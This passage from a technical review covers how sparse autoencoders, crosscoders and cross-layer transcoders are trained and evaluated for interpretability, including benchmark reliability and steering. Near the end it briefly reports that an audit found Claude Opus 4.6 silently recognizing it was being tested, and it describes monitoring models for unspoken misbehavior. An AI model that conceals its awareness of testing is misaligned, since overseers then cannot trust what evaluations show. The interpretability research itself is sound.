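The recipe also includes a step meant to prevent features from dying in the first place. Before training, Anthropic runs a sample of data through the encoder and sets each feature's bias so that the feature is active on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of tokens. With a million features, each is active on 1% of tokens, and about 10,000 are active on an average token, compared with about half a million under the April recipe.

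The constant of 10,000 suits large dictionaries. With 131,072 features, each would start out active on 7.6% of tokens. With 16,384, each would start out active on 61%. With fewer than 10,000, the rule gives a rate above 100%, which is impossible, so anyone training a small dictionary has to choose a lower constant.

The bias matters so much because of the encoder's initial weights. Each entry of the decoder matrix is drawn from a uniform distribution between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives columns of length about 0.58. Each encoder row is a copy of the matching decoder column multiplied by $n/m$. Anthropic had warned in April that the initial reconstruction error grows with dictionary size. The $n/m$ factor counters this by shrinking each feature's response as the number of features rises.

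It also makes the initial pre-activations very small. With the invented vector length of 5,000 and a million features, they vary by only about 0.003 from token to token, so a feature's bias must be about 0.007 below its threshold for the feature to be active on 1% of tokens. Every feature is then inside the window on every token, so all million get threshold gradients from the first step. This may be why Anthropic considers the bias setting important for avoiding dead features, although it doesn't explain why.

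### The remaining settings

| | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity penalty | L1, weighted by column length | Tanh, weighted by column length |
| Initial encoder | Decoder's transpose | Decoder's transpose times $n/m$ |
| Initial encoder bias | Zero | Gives each feature a chosen firing rate |
| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-4}$ |
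| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Penalty warm-up | First 5% of steps | Entire run |
| Dead features | Left alone | Pre-act loss |

The data scaling, Adam settings, gradient clipping and learning-rate decay are the same as before, and Anthropic still rescales the decoder columns to length 1 after training. It believes even the larger batch is below the critical size. The learning rate and the number of steps vary with the compute budget.

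The sparsity coefficient now reaches its full value only at the last step. This gives training far longer to move features toward useful directions before the penalty becomes strong, but it also makes unfinished runs harder to judge. Halfway through a run with a final $\lambda_S$ of 20, the coefficient is 10, so L0 will probably be well above its final value. Extending a finished run is also awkward, because a longer run would have had a different coefficient at every step.

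### Ambiguities for anyone reimplementing it

The published description leaves several settings open, including $\lambda_S$, which it gives as "around 10" in one place and 20 by default in another. In the example without interference, raising $\lambda_S$ from 10 to 20 raises the minimum strength of a worthwhile feature from 3.2 to 4.5. A coefficient that rises steadily from 0 to 20 averages 10 over the run, which could explain the two values, but nothing indicates that Anthropic meant this.

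The initial threshold is also unclear. Anthropic defines $t$ as the log threshold and initializes it to 0.1, which would make the threshold $e^{0.1}\approx1.1$, but 0.1 could also be the intended threshold itself. In the example with 5,000 dimensions and a million features, a rough calculation favors a threshold of 0.1. Each of the 10,000 active features starts with an activation close to its threshold and a direction that leans slightly toward $\mathbf{x}$. With a threshold of 1.1, their sum points along $\mathbf{x}$ but overshoots it, at about 3.4 times its length. With a threshold of 0.1, the sum is only about 0.3 times the length of $\mathbf{x}$. The calculation assumes that the data has no preferred directions, so it gives a reason to try both values but doesn't prove which one Anthropic used.

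Anthropic's printed formula for the pre-act loss has $f_i$ where the version above has $\pi_i$. Since $f_i$ is zero for every inactive feature, the printed loss would not depend on how far an inactive feature is below its threshold. Outside the window, the printed loss could lower the threshold but not raise the pre-activation. Anthropic probably meant the pre-activation, given the name of the loss.

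Two of the printed derivatives are also questionable. The derivative of JumpReLU with respect to its input is the ordinary one, 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. With this derivative, the encoder would not receive the window's gradient, although according to the text that gradient reaches all parameters. The derivative with respect to $t$ is $-e^{t}/\varepsilon$ inside the window, which matches Google DeepMind's derivative with respect to the threshold itself. But $t$ is the threshold's logarithm, so the chain rule gives an extra factor of $e^t$. That factor is about 1.1 or 0.1, depending on the initial threshold, and Adam cancels much of its effect.

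Anthropic first published the initialization range as $\pm1/n$ and later corrected it to $\pm1/\sqrt{n}$. At $n = 5{,}000$ dimensions, anyone who copied the earlier version started with decoder columns about 70 times too short.

### Why tanh might work this time

Eleven months earlier, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues had reported in *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning* that autoencoders trained with a tanh penalty had too many dense, uninterpretable features. The January recipe uses tanh again without explaining what changed, so any explanation is an inference.

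One difference is the threshold. In a ReLU autoencoder, a faintly active feature incurs only a small penalty. At an activation of 0.05, the tanh penalty is 3.9 out of a possible 20. A JumpReLU with a threshold near 1 rules out these faint activations, so every active feature incurs almost the full penalty. This makes the tanh penalty a better approximation of the number of active features, but it doesn't explain why there would be fewer dense features, since an L0 penalty doesn't discourage them either.

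It seems more likely that Anthropic had become less worried about dense features. In June 2024, Cunningham and Conerly reported in *Comparing TopK and Gated SAEs to standard SAEs* that dense features were much more interpretable in a large dictionary with a low L0. Both later worked on the January recipe. The long warm-up and the new initialization could also have improved the features, but Anthropic has published no test that separates these explanations.

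Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* that JumpReLU with a tanh penalty did slightly better on squared error and L0 than the alternatives they tried, but they suspect that other combinations could do about as well.

### A trial outside Anthropic

According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, other researchers mostly ignored the recipe at first because it came without code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification. The post describes trying the recipe for the paper *Sparse but Wrong*, to train JumpReLU autoencoders for comparison with BatchTopK ones.

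The writer had found Google DeepMind's version very hard to train. It needed about 2 billion tokens, and for roughly the first billion, L0 barely fell and raising the sparsity coefficient seemed to have no effect. It had never worked for the writer on toy models. Anthropic's version behaved more like a standard L1 autoencoder. L0 responded to the coefficient, and training took far fewer tokens. It also worked on toy models, where L0 tended to settle at the true number of active directions over a range of coefficients, though less reliably than with an L1 penalty.

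The window width could account for much of the difference. When the data is scaled as in Anthropic's recipe, Google DeepMind's usual setting corresponds to a width of about 0.048 on Gemma-2-2B. Anthropic's window is about 40 times as wide, which makes the gradient less accurate but much steadier. But the trial changed the whole recipe, so we can't tell which part helped. The result is also only one researcher's experience, and Google DeepMind has trained hundreds of autoencoders successfully with its own settings. The open-source library SAELens now includes Anthropic's method.

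### Crosscoders

An autoencoder reconstructs activation vectors at one layer, but a concept can persist in the residual stream through many layers. Separate autoencoders may then learn a separate feature for it at each layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoid this by training one dictionary on several layers together. If $\mathbf{x}^l$ is the activation vector at layer $l$, then

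$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l}W_e^l\,\mathbf{x}^l+\mathbf{b}_e\Big)\qquad\quad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^l=W_d^l\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d^l$$

Each feature has a single activation but a different decoder column at every layer. The loss adds up the squared errors and weights each activation by the summed lengths of its columns:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_l\lVert\mathbf{x}^l-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^l\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_l\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^l\rVert_2$$

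The crosscoder work came three months before the January recipe, so this is the April 2024 penalty extended to several layers. Lindsey and colleagues could instead have joined all of a feature's columns into one long vector and used its length. If a feature has columns of length 3 and 4 at two layers, the sum is 7, while the joined vector has length 5. A feature with a single column of length 5 gets a weight of 5 either way. Summing therefore discourages features from spreading across layers, which helps researchers find layer-specific features. It also makes the loss directly comparable with the total loss of separate autoencoders. Joining the columns gives a better tradeoff between squared error and the number of features active across the whole model.

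Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder, trained on all layers of an 18-layer model, to 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But each crosscoder feature has weights for every layer, so a crosscoder with a million features takes as much compute to train as 18 autoencoders with a million each. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice the compute of the autoencoders to reach the same loss. The crosscoder's advantage was much clearer when they counted active features across the whole model, because a concept that persists through all 18 layers counts once instead of 18 times.

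The features' decoder directions usually drifted considerably from layer to layer, even where the decoder columns stayed long. A method that looks for the same direction at every layer would miss many of these matches.

The same design can compare two models. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. Most features had substantial columns in both models, but 4,000 to 5,000 were exclusive to each. Some of these exclusive features were striking, but most were not immediately interpretable. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (February 2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features tended to be dense and to respond to several unrelated things. A feature exclusive to one model therefore does not necessarily represent something gained or lost in fine-tuning.

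### Cross-layer transcoders

Crosscoders describe what a model represents at several layers, but not how it computes one representation from another. For that, Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of the MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{f}^k$ holds the features that read from layer $k$, the predicted output at layer $l$ is

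$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^l=\sum_{k=1}^{l}W_d^{k\to l}\,\mathbf{f}^k$$

Training minimizes the squared error summed over layers plus a tanh penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_l\lVert\mathbf{y}^l-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^l\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{k}\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,f_i^k\,\lVert\mathbf{D}_i^k\rVert_2\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{D}_i^k$ is the vector formed by concatenating all of the feature's decoder columns, an option that was rejected in the crosscoder work. The switch makes sense because Ameisen and colleagues wanted features that span layers, so that a single feature replaces a chain of near-identical ones.

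The inputs and outputs are different vectors, so the encoder can't start as the decoder's transpose, and both sets of weights start at random. Ameisen and colleagues drew the decoder weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{Ln}$ and $1/\sqrt{Ln}$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $n$ the dimension of the residual stream. If a feature writes to every layer, its decoder vectors joined together have a length of about 0.58, the same as a decoder column in the January recipe.

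They trained dictionaries of several sizes on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the largest runs:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| L0, all layers together | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized error, averaged over layers | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The low L0 is the most impressive number. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, so the transcoder uses about five newly active features per layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of the model's MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions, the model's most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. They excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, which made the test fairly demanding.

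For Haiku, they had to raise the sparsity coefficient as the dictionary grew to keep L0 from rising too. They increased the number of steps slightly more slowly than the number of features, and lowered the learning rate in proportion to the inverse square root of compute. They describe these rules as rough guesses. Performance was significantly worse when they did not shuffle individual tokens.

Some groups outside the large laboratories have enough computing power for this training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, trained on a billion tokens, would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. One with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take about 3,800 hours. Skipping inactive features in most of the calculations could reduce the computation needed. JumpReLU complicates this, because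 inactive features inside the window still need gradients. The team thought these gradients might not matter, but had not tested this.

The method also works outside Anthropic. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* largely followed the published method. Its best transcoder had an L0 of 79 and predicted the same token in 59% of cases.

The sparsity penalty can, however, favor a misleading description of the computation. Suppose a model computes B from A at one layer and C from B at the next. A faithful description uses three active features, for a total penalty of about $3\lambda$. But if A is enough to predict the later outputs, a single early feature can write all of them for a penalty of about $\lambda$. Adding columns at later layers barely increases the penalty, because the tanh has already leveled off. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful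 Circuits* demonstrates this in a small Boolean model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder represented a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper offers only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models.

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar problem. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. The shorter path is much easier to read, but it hides a feedback loop, visible in the separate transcoders, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. Whether the shorter path is an improvement depends on whether Haiku or any other model uses the loop, and that can't be determined from the reconstruction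 error.

### Changes to training since January 2025

The clearest later improvement to the recipe is a new way to choose the starting directions. In October 2025 Anthropic described data point initialization, which replaces random directions with noisy copies of real activation vectors:

1. Pick one random activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ for each feature.
2. Subtract the average $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ of the chosen vectors.
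3. Mix the result with a random vector $\mathbf{r}$ to get $\mathbf{w}=s(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})+(1-s)\,\mathbf{r}$.
4. Use $\mathbf{w}$ as the feature's encoder row and its decoder column.

Activation vectors are common in some directions and rare in others, so starting features in random directions wastes many of them on regions with little data. The October 2023 recipe used the same fact when it pointed dead features toward badly reconstructed inputs. Data point initialization does something similar for the whole dictionary before training begins.

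In an autoencoder with 524,000 features, trained on an early version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had only been through pretraining, the method with $s=0.8$ reduced L0 by about 17% and squared error by about 4%. Because both fell, the method improved the tradeoff between sparsity and error. For crosscoders whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and later ones, the reductions were about 1% and 2%, with $s=0.4$. Anthropic doesn't report interpretability ratings for either, or say whether it rescales the data before mixing. If the data vectors have length $\sqrt{n}$ and the random vectors are much shorter, even $s=0.4$ would leave little randomness, so the value of $s$ may not carry over to other setups.

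Anthropic has also tried different kinds of dictionary. Its research page, the Transformer Circuits Thread, lists a July 2025 study of transcoders built from sparse mixtures of linear transforms. In June 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that changed the training data instead of the network. Its interpretability researchers often use autoencoders to investigate transcripts of worrying model behavior, but one transcript can have millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. For the experiment, they averaged the residual stream over each turn of conversation and trained the autoencoder on the averages. With an L0 of 100, a 500-token turn has 100 active features instead of 50,000 feature activations.

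The team tested averaged features on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn in 77% of cases. They were less accurate than ordinary features at identifying a turn among ten random ones (74% against 95%), because ordinary features often pick up specific words and phrases. Averaging therefore suits questions about a model's general behavior but loses detail.

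### Anthropic's tools in 2026

Sparse autoencoders are now one of several tools at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the company learned a great deal from them, but that their output still needs a lot of interpretation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of the language model learns to describe an activation vector in words, and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it helped reveal cases in which the model recognized a test without saying so.

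Other recent work uses no trained dictionary. Anthropic's October 2026 update improves the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out concepts from a model's middle layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) goes back to individual MLP neurons, the units that sparse autoencoders were meant to improve on. In open models, selected neurons steered behavior about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

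The team's goals have changed along with its tools. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehavior that they don't put into words. For that purpose, a dictionary can be incomplete as long as its features are reliable for the behavior in question.

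## Tests of whether better training gives more useful features

The training changes since October 2023 have aimed at lower error, greater sparsity and fewer dead features. People who use a dictionary want to detect a concept, steer a model's behavior or find out how the model reached an answer. In tests of these uses, the newer designs usually beat the standard one, but simpler methods that need no autoencoder often beat them all. Some of the tests are too noisy to rank the designs.

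### Whether the model responds to feature directions

A feature can look meaningful to people without being used in the language model's computation. In Anthropic's April 2024 update, Jack Lindsey tested for this with a standard autoencoder on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. Lindsey took tokens on which a feature was active, set its activation to zero or doubled it, and compared the rise in the transformer's loss with the effect of other changes of the same size. Random directions are a weak control because activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, and the decoder columns probably concentrate in the important ones. Lindsey therefore added stronger controls and concluded that feature directions are "high-leverage" ways to influence the output, but called the results preliminary.

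Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that how much a feature direction affects GPT-2's predictions depends on how sparse the autoencoder is. In the blog version of the study, Daniel (2024) reports that moving along any feature direction changed the predictions more than moving in a uniformly random direction. A better baseline is the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activation vectors. Compared with this baseline, features from some dictionaries had more effect and features from others had less. Features from sparser autoencoders (those with a lower L0) had more effect, but this may be because they lie closer to the directions in which the data varies most.

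Daniel also points out a possible flaw in ablation tests. Switching off an active feature subtracts part of the original activation vector, and perturbations that do this have an unusually large effect even when the rest of their direction is random. This may be why Lindsey found that ablating a feature had a much larger effect than doubling it, although both move the vector by the same distance.

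The GPT-2 study included end-to-end autoencoders, which are trained to preserve the language model's predictions instead of just its activation vectors. Their features had no more effect on the output than features from ordinary training, though they might be expected to have the strongest effects.

### Anthropic's August 2024 evaluations

By June 2024 Anthropic had confirmed that gated and TopK autoencoders have lower error, but its blind ratings showed no clear difference between the designs. In August it described two further tests, with Claude as the judge.

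In the contrastive test, Claude writes a pair of sentences for each concept on a list that includes sarcasm, the placebo effect and unbalanced parentheses in code. The two sentences are as similar as possible, but only one involves the concept. The team looks for features that are active on one sentence and not the other. Claude then sees text that usually activates such a feature and has to predict which of the two sentences activated it. A "flower" feature that responds to one kind of flower but not another would do badly. In the sorting test, Claude sees the strongest examples for two features and has to predict which feature a new example activates. Random guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

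The team already believed that lower loss meant better features, so from many possible scores it chose those that improved as a standard autoencoder's loss fell. This is partly circular, because a score chosen for tracking the loss can't provide independent evidence that lower loss means better features.

The comparison covered six variants on a medium-sized model, using about 260,000 features and 400 million training tokens for the standard autoencoder. At a given squared error, the newer variants scored better than the standard design. The differences among the newer variants were too small for the tests to detect, and the team suggested that ease of use and robustness at scale might matter more. At equal error, the newer variants also tend to have a lower L0, which often makes features easier to interpret. Their better scores may therefore partly reflect this gain in sparsity rather than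 a separate improvement.

The August results also help explain why Anthropic returned to the tanh penalty in its January 2025 recipe. The team had abandoned the penalty in February 2024 because it produced many uninterpretable dense features. In the August tests, the tanh autoencoders had about as many dense features as the other variants, and these were roughly as interpretable. The team's best guess was that the April 2024 training changes had fixed the problem, but it ran no experiments to isolate the cause.

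### Where SAEBench agrees with the frontier

*SAEBench* covers more uses and more designs. Its main collection has over 200 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with seven designs, three widths and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The JumpReLU autoencoders follow Google DeepMind's method, so the results do not directly test Anthropic's January 2025 recipe. Three of the eight measures are loss recovered, automated interpretability and absorption. The others are:

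| Test | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Find the one feature, or the few features, that best classify text by a known concept such as sentiment |
| RAVEL | Edit features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still believes that people there speak French |
| Spurious correlation removal | Train a classifier that confuses profession with gender, then switch off the gender features and see whether it improves |
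| Targeted probe perturbation | Switch off the features for one class and check that classifiers for other classes still work |
| Unlearning | Suppress features for dangerous biology and check that other knowledge survives |

When the standard ReLU design is compared with the others, the benchmark's feature tests mostly agree with the sparsity-reconstruction frontier. ReLU autoencoders had the worst loss recovered, and every other design also beat them on absorption, RAVEL and the two tests that switch off features. This is the benchmark's best evidence that the newer designs improve more than the metrics they were built to improve.

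Among the newer designs, a better frontier did not always go with better results on other measures. With 65,000 features and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best frontier, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated and Matryoshka autoencoders. But Matryoshka autoencoders led on five of the eight measures in the usual L0 range. Autoencoders trained with p-annealing did better than gated ones on absorption but worse on loss recovered. The ReLU design did best in one case, probing with a single feature, using autoencoders with 65,000 features and an L0 above 200.

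Larger dictionaries had higher automated interpretability scores, but most designs other than Matryoshka got worse at separating concepts as dictionary size increased, as in the earlier Matryoshka tests. Every autoencoder received the same amount of training data, so the larger dictionaries had fewer examples per feature, which may account for some of the decline. On the smaller Pythia model, Matryoshka autoencoders were no better than the others at removing spurious correlations, perhaps because that model represents concepts like profession too weakly for the test to work.

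### How much noise the benchmark contains

In 2026 Chanin checked whether six of these evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing, can reliably tell autoencoders apart. One check ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The spread gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
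|---|---|---|
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall separation | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A test with little noise can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them repeatedly during training. When the tests switched off 500 features, scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With only 10 features switched off, the spurious correlation removal score still fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders. On artificial data with known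 features, that score was negatively correlated with true quality when the test switched off many features. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

This weakens the case for nested dictionaries, because Matryoshka autoencoders led on five measures and the two that failed are among them. The absorption result stands because the audit did not examine that measure. RAVEL's overall score also stands because it had little noise.

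Most published improvements are smaller than the difference between BatchTopK and Matryoshka. To imitate a typical comparison, Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best with each seed. Squared error remained the most precise way to tell autoencoders apart, which helps explain why researchers keep optimizing it even though its connection to usefulness is uncertain.

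### Detecting concepts that are already known

Someone who has labeled examples of a concept can use a linear probe instead of an autoencoder. This is a stronger baseline than the one usually used to evaluate autoencoders in sparse probing. All the autoencoders in *SAEBench* scored much higher than probes on individual residual-stream coordinates, which scored 0.65, but ordinary baselines outperformed them on several of the benchmark's tasks.

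Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2025, using the 113 classification datasets that Chanin later found to be the most reliable test. Classifiers built on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over good probes trained on the activation vectors. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that autoencoder features did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts. Because of such results, the team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, though Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. Both studies relied mainly on JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2, so the shrinkage caused by the old L1 recipe can't explain their results.

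A probe has the advantage because its direction is trained for one task, while the autoencoder's directions are trained to reconstruct the model's activations on all kinds of text. Suppose two classes of text differ by two standard deviations along the best direction, and the noise is equal in all directions. A probe that finds this direction classifies 84% of examples correctly. Along a feature direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the best one, the classes differ by only 1.4 standard deviations, and accuracy falls to 76%.

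Better training could narrow the gap if it can correct errors in the feature directions. *Feature Hedging* (2025) suggests one such error. When a dictionary is too narrow, a feature can absorb parts of other features that are correlated with it. The paper says this may be a core reason why autoencoders lose to supervised methods, and it proposes an improved Matryoshka autoencoder. But even perfect directions would at best match a probe on a task with plenty of labels. The stronger argument for autoencoders is that they can suggest concepts for which nobody has yet collected labels.

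### Steering

Researchers can steer a model by fixing one feature at a chosen activation $\alpha$ and leaving the rest of the vector alone, including the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The new activation vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}+(\alpha-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

When the feature is inactive, steering adds $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$. The encoder affects only the size of the added vector, which the experimenter can tune. Changes to training that correct shrinkage or sharpen thresholds therefore improve steering only if they also improve the decoder directions.

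*AxBench* (2025) compared steering methods on Gemma 2 and concluded that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. A language model rates each steered response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any 0 makes the score 0, so a response that includes the concept but gets 0 for fluency scores 0 overall.

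One reply is that the benchmark used the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that detect a pattern in the input from those that have an understandable effect on the output, and found that few features do both well. Features are usually labeled by the text that activates them, so choosing one by its label often gives a feature that activates on text about baseball, for example, but does not make the model write about it.

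Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested a better way to select features from Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, discarded rare tags, along with features that had little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. The selected features steered almost as well as the benchmark's LoRA baseline, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but less well than a prompt asking for the concept.

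That is a substantial recovery without retraining any autoencoder, but the comparison favors their method in two ways. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas the original benchmark used the same strength for all of them. They also tested concepts for which the dictionary had a well-matched feature, so the result shows that good steering features exist, but not that every concept someone needs has one. The method also requires labeled text, which gives up one of the main advantages of an autoencoder, that it can be trained without labels.

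The effect of sparsity on steering is unsettled. Jørgensen and Hansen report that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) linked interpretability with steering success most clearly in sparse JumpReLU autoencoders. They themselves found that dictionaries with either high or low L0 could steer well.

### Random models and partly random autoencoders

If interpretability scores measure what a language model has learned, features from an untrained model should score poorly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the trained and random models had similar scores, and the scores were closest for the larger models. As a control, the team fed a trained model a new random vector for every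 token, and the scores fell to about chance.

A random transformer still carries information about its input. If the word "sheet" always enters as the same vector, later layers will contain a recognizable trace of it, and a feature that responds to "sheet" is a correct description of that trace. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with the interpretability score than of a problem with the autoencoder. On a different measure, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers of the trained models, while in the random models they stayed specific to one or a few tokens. The study used only one autoencoder design, so it doesn't show whether other training methods would find more abstract features.

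Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. They trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with either the encoder directions or the decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. In a milder version, the decoder columns could change as long as their cosine similarity with their starting directions stayed at least 0.8.

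The milder version nearly matched full training. A JumpReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 160 explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training, and a BatchTopK one had an interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90. But these columns were far from random. A column that keeps 0.8 of its length along its starting direction still has a perpendicular component of 0.6, which can point anywhere. The column can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the direction it would learn without the restriction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

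Freezing a component completely did much more damage. Explained variance fell to about 60%, and RAVEL scores for BatchTopK fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Sparse probing scores changed little. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. Probing uses the feature activations, and the encoder that computes them was still free to learn, which helps explain the result. With a frozen encoder, the score fell to 0.65, the same score *SAEBench* reports for raw residual-stream coordinates.

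These baselines are still useful. If a new training method can't clearly beat a partly frozen autoencoder on a test, its score doesn't show that the test measures what the autoencoder learned in training. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of autoencoders.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that in runs with little compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the decoder columns from different seeds were hardly more alike than those of random dictionaries. The reconstruction curve alone therefore can't show when the features have settled.

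Disagreement between seeds does not prove that the features are false. If a model had 10 million features and each run found a random million of them, two runs would share only about 10% of their features, even if every feature was real. This explanation works better for rare features than for common ones, because dictionaries are more likely to include common concepts, so every run should find them.

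Reproducibility also depends on the recipe. In the GPT-2 tests described earlier, gated autoencoders trained from different seeds agreed with each other far less than L1 ones did. A design with a better frontier can therefore be less reproducible, which matters to anyone who wants to keep using a monitor built on a particular feature after retraining the dictionary.

### Choosing the wrong L0

An autoencoder can learn wrong directions because it has too few or too many active features. For example, if the data contains two features with perpendicular directions, and the inputs $(1,\,0)$, $(0,\,1)$ and $(1,\,1)$ are equally common, the true average is 1.33 active features per input.

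If only one feature can be active, the true directions reconstruct the first two inputs perfectly but leave a squared error of 1 on the third, for an average of 0.33. The autoencoder can lower the average to 0.13 by keeping one column at $(1,\,0)$ and tilting the other to $(0.53,\,0.85)$, but the second column then mixes the two features.

With two active features on every input, the true directions give zero reconstruction error. So do two columns tilted away from each other, such as the directions of $(1,\,-0.2)$ and $(-0.2,\,1)$, because the autoencoder can combine them to produce all three inputs. An average of 1.33 active features per input rules out both mistakes, since only the true directions then reach zero error.

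*Sparse but Wrong* argues that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. This also affects comparisons between autoencoders, because lower error counts as better at every L0 on a frontier plot, including values at which the lowest error requires mixed features.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, and the best value differs between tests. In *SAEBench*, a lower L0 often helped interpretability, but scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were best above 400. The paper suggests 50 to 150 as a compromise. *SynthSAEBench* found, on artificial data, that L0 controls a tradeoff between precision (avoiding false alarms) and recall (catching every case). A monitor for a rare danger might need high recall, while a researcher browsing features would probably prefer precision.

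Even with the right L0, an autoencoder may not find the true features. In their test on artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues gave every autoencoder the true L0 of 20 and the true number of features. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43%, far more than the other three designs. TopK's fixed limit on active features per input, which later designs relaxed to improve reconstruction, seems to have helped it find the true directions. The artificial features occurred independently, so the result may not carry over to language models, where concepts are correlated.

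### Finding mechanisms nobody anticipated

Probing and steering benchmarks start with a named concept, but dictionaries were originally meant to find concepts without anyone naming them first. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses autoencoders this way. It identifies which features matter most for a particular output and how they affect one another, giving a circuit that a person can read. Linear probes can't replace the dictionary here, because someone has to choose the concept for each probe in advance.

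According to the summary in Anthropic's April 2024 update, human raters found the selected features of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model significantly more interpretable than neurons. Removing a few features could eliminate the model's ability to do a task. The researchers also used the circuits to reduce bias by switching off features that a person judged irrelevant. This work came out before the gated and JumpReLU designs, so even the earlier autoencoders were good enough for some circuit analysis.

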